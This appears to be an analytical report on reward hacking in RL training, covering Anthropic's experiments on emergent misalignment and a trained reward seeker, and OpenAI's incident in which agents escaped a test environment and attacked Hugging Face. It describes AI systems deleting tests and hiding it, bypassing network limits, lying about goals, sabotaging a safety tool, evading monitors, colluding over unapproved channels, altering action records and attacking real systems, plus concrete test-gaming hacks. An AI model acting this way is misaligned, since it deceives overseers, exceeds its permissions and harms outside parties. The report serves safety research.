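In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, both because of the backlog and because it had found that misconfigured software had accidentally let some runs train on the model's private reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software and the review process, and wrote a specification that all rewards and environments now have to meet. The teams that had built the environments tested and repaired them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

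The review flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix. This figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so not all of the flagged environments taught cheating. It also counts environments rather than rollouts, so it doesn't measure how much of the training was affected. A figure of 10% is not surprising for tasks made in a hurry, since even in SWE-bench Pro about 30% of tasks were broken, by OpenAI's estimate.

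The freeze probably came too late for most or all of Mythos Preview's training, since the model came out on 7 April.

### How often Mythos Preview cheated in training

To see what the model did during RL, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand rollouts from across much of the run. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated how concerning each one was, and researchers read some of the summaries and the rollouts behind them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives three rates:

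| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Per million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round network restrictions to download data that would shortcut the task | about 0.05% | 500 |
| Succeeded in doing so | about 0.01% | 100 |
| Gave itself more access to its computer after being blocked | about 0.2% | 2,000 |

The lowest rate is imprecise, because 0.01% of 300,000 rollouts is only 30 cases. The three rates also do not add up to a total for reward hacking, since Anthropic gives no rates for other kinds the model engaged in: deleting failing tests, making up missing input data and citing sources it had not consulted.

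In a large training run, even a small percentage of rollouts can be a large number. R1-Zero's training included about 5.3 million rollouts. At Mythos Preview's rates, a run of that size would include about 2,700 attempts to get around the network restrictions and over 500 successes.

A rare cheat can also have a large effect on training. If the only rollout in a group that passes does so by downloading the answer, GRPO gives it a large advantage, as it would any lone success. Anthropic has not said which algorithm it uses, but any method that strengthens above-average rollouts would reinforce the cheat.

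In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote anything about being graded, but when Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text, the translations for about a tenth of the tokens mentioned a grader. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning influenced the deletion.

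Mythos Preview cheated less than earlier Claude models on tests built separately from the training tasks, including one where the model gets a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. So a model can cheat less often than its predecessors and still find more drastic ways to cheat.

### Three taught hacks and what followed

Anthropic published the earlier of its two experiments, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in November 2025. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Anthropic wanted to know whether learning to reward hack through RL had the same effect.

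Researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that the researchers supplied this information either in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on invented articles and blog posts about the hacks. The three hacks were ending the program before the tests ran, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and changing the test report so that every result read "passed".

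As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with fictional criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that its goal was to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

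After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in ordinary chats but still behaved badly in programming work. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was fixed.

Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model, which had learned about the hacks from invented documents, framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from documents alone.

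Grading may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests and wrote a stricter grading rule for the rest, because the original judges had counted confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned. They also suggest that small open models may have a weaker self-concept, which a model needs in order to conclude from its own cheating that it is a bad model.

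A later replication gave a clearer result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. An honest solution would fail, so the model had to cheat to earn the reward. Misalignment, scored as the average of ten measures, rose as the model began to cheat and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. It also stayed low when they trained the model on a version with the loopholes closed. That control makes cheating a much more likely cause of the misbehaviour than RL in general.

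### Telling the model that it may cheat

Anthropic found that a model became safer when its training instructions permitted cheating. The researchers changed only those instructions. When the instructions strictly forbade reward hacking, the model ended up far more misaligned. When they allowed or encouraged hacking, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Researchers call these permissive instructions inoculation prompts.

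The likely explanation is that training reinforces the tendencies that produced the code as well as the code itself. If the prompt forbids cheating and the model passes by cheating, training reinforces breaking rules to succeed, and the tendencies behind that may also make the model lie or sabotage. If the prompt permits cheating, the model writes the same code while following instructions, so training on it should not strengthen dishonesty.

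This is compatible with NVIDIA's finding that a prompt asking for original work greatly reduced cheating on SWE-bench Multilingual, because NVIDIA gave the prompt to models that had finished training. At that point, the result depends only on whether the model obeys the prompt. During RL, the model still earns reward for exploiting a loophole regardless of the prompt, so a prohibition that fails to stop the cheating trains the model to disobey.

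Jose and Stastny used a permission prompt that called reward hacking "aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with it learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. When they compared six prompts, models trained with inoculation prompts had the worst results on two tests. However, they ran each prompt only once, on a 7-billion-parameter model that showed little misalignment to begin with, so their result is weak evidence against the method.

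It would be convenient to give permission once, before RL starts, instead of in every training prompt. Jose and Stastny tried this by fine-tuning Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. By every test of its beliefs, the model was convinced. It defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own hacks. After RL it was more misaligned than the models that had read no such documents:

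| Training | Misalignment score, range over runs |
|---|---|
| RL with loopholes | 0.25–0.36 |
| Documents approving of hacking, then the same RL | 0.37–0.55 |

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and misalignment that the model had learned in pretraining. Whatever the reason, a model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it.

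Permission prompts have a more general weakness. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad examples, such as insecure code, with an added instruction that made the bad behaviour acceptable. The models then did well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the added instruction, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but did not vanish, when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they normally do in RL. The experiments did not use RL, so the size of the effect in a run like Anthropic's is unknown.

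The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses permission prompts in real Claude training, as a backstop in case a reward hack goes undetected. That is a sensible use, but the prompts don't help a model learn anything useful from a flawed task, and in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, the models that had permission learned to hack fastest.

### Eighty flawed environments

The later experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, came out in August 2026. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own RL environments with known loopholes. In each environment, either a model had exploited a loophole in at least one real training run or reviewers had found that a model could.

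In this work, a reward seeker is a model that works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, whether or not its developers wanted that. OpenAI defines the term similarly, with graders ranging from reward models in training to monitors in everyday use. Such a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The trained model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm to get them. Another language model simulated the results of its actions, so the trained model could not damage anything real. According to Anthropic, it broke out of its simulated computer and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. It tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. It also repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat.

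Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before its training on the 80 environments, and on several released Claude models. None of them misbehaved as much as the model did after that training. The before-and-after comparison is more useful because it holds the model's architecture, pretraining and earlier fine-tuning fixed.

Anthropic published a more precise comparison in September. The scenario was a simplified copy of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. The model had to find a hidden piece of text, which it could get only by attacking the simulated site. Anthropic made the attack technically easy to measure willingness rather than skill. The model trained on flawed environments attacked in 38% of runs, with an error range of roughly 26% to 52%. None of the eight production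 models tested, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, attacked the site in any run.

### Good behaviour without a grader

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the reward seeker did no worse than ordinary Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a grader in plain view.

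This is quite different from the 2025 experiment, in which the model acquired hostile goals and lied about them. Part of the difference may be that the earlier experiment began with a pretrained model, whereas Opus 4.8 was a finished product that had learned to behave like a helpful assistant. Astral Codex Ten suggests another possible explanation, that a model which understands its cheating as part of passing a training exercise may not need to revise its picture of itself. The exercise would then give the model permission to cheat without an explicit prompt.

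The blogger nostalgebraist had reached a similar view from everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have both cheated often on benchmarks, but in ordinary work nostalgebraist had seen only minor faults, such as overconfidence and a clickbait style. On this theory, quick habits of style carry over from training to everyday use, while elaborate plans to beat a grader do not, because they achieve nothing outside a graded task. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman instead distinguishes between two kinds of grader. In his view, models can hack an automatic checker but can only flatter or mislead a grader that uses judgement, and they treat people as the second kind.

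If harmful behaviour does stay within graded tasks, that is good news for people who use a chatbot for advice, but less reassuring for people who use agents. A coding agent works in a folder full of tests, often with an instruction to make them pass, which closely resembles a training task. Mythos Preview also addressed a reviewer in tasks that had never mentioned one. Those were training tasks, so something would indeed assess the work, but a model that acts as if there is a grader on so little evidence could do the same in real use.

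### How far the experiments exaggerate

Flaws were much more concentrated in both experiments than they would be in a normal run. All 80 environments in the later experiment had loopholes. In Anthropic's production mix, just over 10% of environments had any problem, and some of those were broken without having a loophole. A normal run also includes many tasks where honest work is the only way to succeed, as well as training that teaches the model to behave well.

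The obvious way to settle this would be to train copies of one model on mixes with, say, 1%, 10% and 50% flawed tasks. No company seems to have published such a test for RL. Dubiński and colleagues did something similar with fine-tuning, by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They asked the models general questions, either normally or with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

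| Share of insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, normal questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, normal questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

On normal questions, mixing even a little helpful chat into the training data hid the problem almost completely. On questions in the code format, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers. Dilution may therefore protect a model less than it appears to, particularly on prompts that resemble the bad examples. However, every insecure answer in this data directly showed the model what to copy, whereas a loophole in an RL task has no effect until the model finds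 it.

RL can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers described the hacks to the model, so it didn't have to discover them. Developers therefore can't use the result to estimate how often cheating will begin by itself. The descriptions may also have caused some of the misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that the invented documents alone, before any RL, made two of their four models significantly more misaligned.

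This objection is much weaker against the later experiment. Models had already exploited some of those 80 loopholes in real runs, and the Mythos Preview rates show that a capable model finds ways to cheat without being told. The 2025 experiment is therefore best read as evidence about what happens after a model learns to cheat.

Nearly all these tests took place in simulations, and a model that detects this may behave worse than it would in the real world, because its actions in a simulation hurt nobody. This could inflate the 38%. It would not easily explain why the production models scored zero in the same simulation, unless training on flawed environments also made the model more likely to treat its surroundings as a game.

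### What carries over to ordinary training

Four incidents soon gave Anthropic reason to look for the same effects in its production models. Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while insisting that the internet it saw was simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets rules and evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

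Milder forms of biased reasoning were common in training. In Mythos 5's run, the most frequent type, at 42% of the flagged rollouts, was an argument that the tests would not check something. An automated classifier measured how often models recognized a constraint, argued their way round it and then broke it. These are percentages of training rollouts:

| Model | Early in RL | Late in RL | Change in points |
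|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The rates don't rise during a run, as they should if RL were consistently rewarding this reasoning, so Anthropic concludes that its environments do not directly encourage it. But the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. A model that learns to solve more tasks honestly has fewer occasions to make excuses, so a flat overall rate could hide a rising rate on the tasks it still can't solve.

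The closest match to the Mythos 5 incident came from a group of tasks that used websites and desktop programs. Some of these tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model then tried whatever else it could, including inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting other people's accounts. It justified this by saying that the website was only a simulation, which was true in training. Such cases made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's rollouts, and within the affected group of tasks their rate fell from 0.65% early in the run to 0.14% late in the run.

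Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the incident, in which the model made the same excuse when it was no longer true. The falling rate is evidence that training was not steadily building up a habit of making this excuse. A weaker link to training is more plausible, in which a model that is unsure where it is may guess that nothing around it is real because most of what it encounters in RL is simulated.

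The assessment also compared production models on new simulated tests. In one, a security exercise had no solution within the permitted systems, and an automated auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the other, the model could finish an ordinary engineering task only by crossing the limits of its simulated computer. The table shows how often models took a severely harmful action in the exercise and how often they tried to cross the limits in the engineering tasks:

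| Model | Severe harm in the exercise | Tried to cross the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason some models cross limits more than others, and that removing exploitable environments helped the newer models. The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 fit this explanation, as both came after the April clean-up. But Mythos 5 also came after the clean-up, according to the order of Anthropic's releases, and it did far worse than its predecessors in the security exercise, so something else must have mattered too.

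Anthropic thinks it knows part of the answer. It had built a few training tasks to teach restraint, for example by making an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them but with a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the restraint tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version.

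It now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's RL run and continued training it with a wider range of restraint tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. This is one comparison on 12 scenarios, but it is better evidence about training than any comparison between different models, because the released and new versions share the same training up to the checkpoint. It also suggests that removing flawed tasks is only part of the remedy, since a model that has never been rewarded for stopping is unlikely to stop when it meets an obstacle that nobody planned.

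## How an unreleased OpenAI model learned to work around limits

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of hacking skills that included many tasks its models could not solve. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline escaped their test environment, entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the unreleased model Internal Model 1. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the intrusion and whose cheating had made METR's measurements unreliable a month earlier. OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 partly to be more persistent and to collaborate better with other agents. After the incident, the company used automated monitors to search the reasoning and actions in rollouts from the RL runs used to train the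 model.

### Probing that earned reward

Over one of those runs, agents increasingly probed outside their tasks. They searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools, especially when an expected tool or connection was missing. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says the scale of its runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

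In one OpenAI example, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a simulated social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent explored its computer, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. Another agent was asked to recreate a software library it could not see. It gained access to the original, copied it and also earned a reward.

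OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour may have contributed to what the model did in July, and the evidence supports little more than that. OpenAI gives examples of rewarded probing but does not compare how common it was in rewarded rollouts and in rollouts overall, whereas *Maco-RL* makes that comparison for copying. Probing may also have increased because the model was working for longer or had become better at finding weaknesses. The monitoring also benefited from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect the types of behaviour seen in the incident.

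### Teamwork outside the permitted channel

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams. A collaboration tool lets an agent start several subagents, divide the work among them and exchange information with them. Without the tool, each agent is supposed to work alone, but the monitors detected rare cases in training where agents communicated anyway.

Communication between agents often began when one agent saved a note for itself where others could read it. Another agent found the note, inferred that it was not alone and began leaving messages in the same place. OpenAI made up an example of a typical message, in which an agent gives its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. The first real request that OpenAI found came on 12 May, when an agent asked whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task.

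OpenAI believes the habit generalized from team training. When agents work as a team, asking for help and sharing results make success more likely, so RL strengthens both. The model uses the same weights when it works alone, and a reward for good teamwork doesn't teach it where teamwork is forbidden. RL can also directly reinforce sending unapproved messages when they help an agent pass a task, and OpenAI reports that this happened.

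The overall rate of unapproved communication stayed roughly flat over the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives some support to OpenAI's explanation. About 1,200 agents used the main unapproved channel in July, and some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Taking that risk would not help an agent raise its own score. It would make more sense if team training had rewarded agents for a shared result, but OpenAI has not explained how it divides rewards within a team.

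A simpler possible explanation is that Internal Model 1 learned to look for an unapproved channel through direct practice, since agents were already using one while it was still in training. If so, the team tasks mattered less.

### Tasks with no reward for stopping

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that the attack worked. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved channel. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

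METR reports that the benchmark's developers consider roughly 30–40% of the target programs impossible to attack through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved, some of which may just be very hard. If both figures are right, models had already found correct answers to some tasks in unintended ways.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had given some of them far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the others.

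Rewarding only success encourages this. Suppose a pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0. On an impossible task, an agent that stops and explains the problem gets 0, and so does one that keeps trying, except in the rare cases where a workaround earns 1. Unless the reward includes a penalty for effort, as Composer 2's did, stopping can never score better than continuing.

The comparison within a group makes this worse. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, but GRPO illustrates the problem. Suppose seven of eight rollouts stop honestly and one uses a forbidden workaround:

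| Reward for the workaround | Reward for stopping | Advantage of the workaround | Advantage of each honest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

In the first row, training makes honest stopping less likely even though it was the right response. Giving half credit for stopping doesn't change the update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks along with the gap between them. Without that division, half credit would make the update smaller, but the update would still favour the workaround. For training to favour honest stopping, the verifier has to detect the workaround and score it below an honest stop.

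It also has to distinguish impossible tasks from possible ones. If stopping always earned 0.5, an agent would earn more on average by abandoning any task it had less than an even chance of passing. Composer similarly asked unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits.

### A check that did not exist

The agents did not need to break into Hugging Face to get a good score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so they could have submitted the answers they worked out and passed.

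However, some agents had read the benchmark's paper and public code, which described a second check on whether the agent had used the intended flaw. They told the others, and many agents spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate or learn how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort but did not improve their scores.

Their mistake was understandable, because the public scoring code does penalize answers obtained in unintended ways, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points out.

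METR and Redwood examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because an AI system classified the agents' motives, the investigators had little time to check its work, and the two motives often overlapped.

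Someone who knew only the scoring code would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop, so the reward predicted their behaviour poorly. The agents acted on habits from earlier training and on a guess about what would score well. Similarly, Anthropic's model trained on flawed environments behaved worse when it expected a grader.

The imagined check did not make the agents honest either. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. In response, at least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed interest in altering the record of their own actions. Adding a check for cheating may therefore lead an agent to conceal more unless it also has an acceptable way to stop.

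Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part. A few refused to join, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

### OpenAI's changes to training

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards were a response both to this incident and to OpenAI's concern about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra.

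The company announced these changes to RL:

- It is extending the use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. They reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- It is building environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents.
- New long tasks will teach agents to stay within their permissions even after they find exposed passwords, new tools or persuasive peers.
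- Reward models that detect unsafe behaviour will cover more of training, and other changes will reward honesty about actions and failures.
- Rules based on severity will determine whether staff must contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one.

OpenAI now also monitors all RL training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

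The new graders directly address the problem in the table if they can distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. In a later Anthropic experiment with Mythos 5, extra restraint tasks reduced biased reasoning, which is some evidence that rewarding an agent for stopping can work. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparison of models trained with and without its changes.

The changes did not end the problem immediately. On 20 September, another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Outsiders don't know how much of the new training that model had received, which weakens the escape as evidence against the training.

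### How much training explains

OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company later attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. But some of the best evidence that safeguards mattered more than the models' misalignment comes from a test OpenAI itself built afterwards. In that test, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt used in OpenAI's products.

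The July evaluations had neither, and OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on them. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Staff had also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using unapproved messages and internet access, and on 27 June, staff investigating an alert advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of its agents' role about a week after the breach.

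Another commenter on the LessWrong copy blames the benchmark, in which agents were told to hack, warned that they would fail for using the wrong method and, in many cases, given impossible tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different objection to OpenAI's account in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, arguing that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

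Training and safeguards are hard to rank as causes of the intrusion because it required both agents that would attempt it and systems that allowed it. The 100-fold reduction is good evidence that the incident could have been prevented without retraining the model, but it is little evidence of how the model acquired the tendency. Similarly, NVIDIA's prompt against looking up solutions reduced cheating without showing where the cheating came from.

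The independent investigation neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's findings about the training run, because its agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 rollouts. They could not run Internal Model 1, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Their work is still strong evidence about what the agents did in July.

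Comparing models could help isolate the effect of training. A search for agents that had used the main channel found 1,074 rollouts from Internal Model 1 and 122 from Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which model's agents were more likely to join the channel without knowing how many agents the company launched with each model.

On 19 July, agents running a third model, also unreleased and from the same family as Astra, used material left by earlier agents to gain unauthorized access to OpenAI's systems, so the behaviour was not unique to Internal Model 1. The two models may still have shared training tasks, or many capable models might have done the same given the opportunity.

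The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more direct test, in which developers remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. OpenAI could train copies of one starting model with and without the team tasks, and with and without rewards for stopping, then give every copy impossible tasks in a simulated network. Running each copy with and without the product's system prompt would show how much the safeguards matter for each kind of training. OpenAI has locked away the weights of Internal Model 1, so not even its own researchers could query the original model when METR and Redwood investigated.
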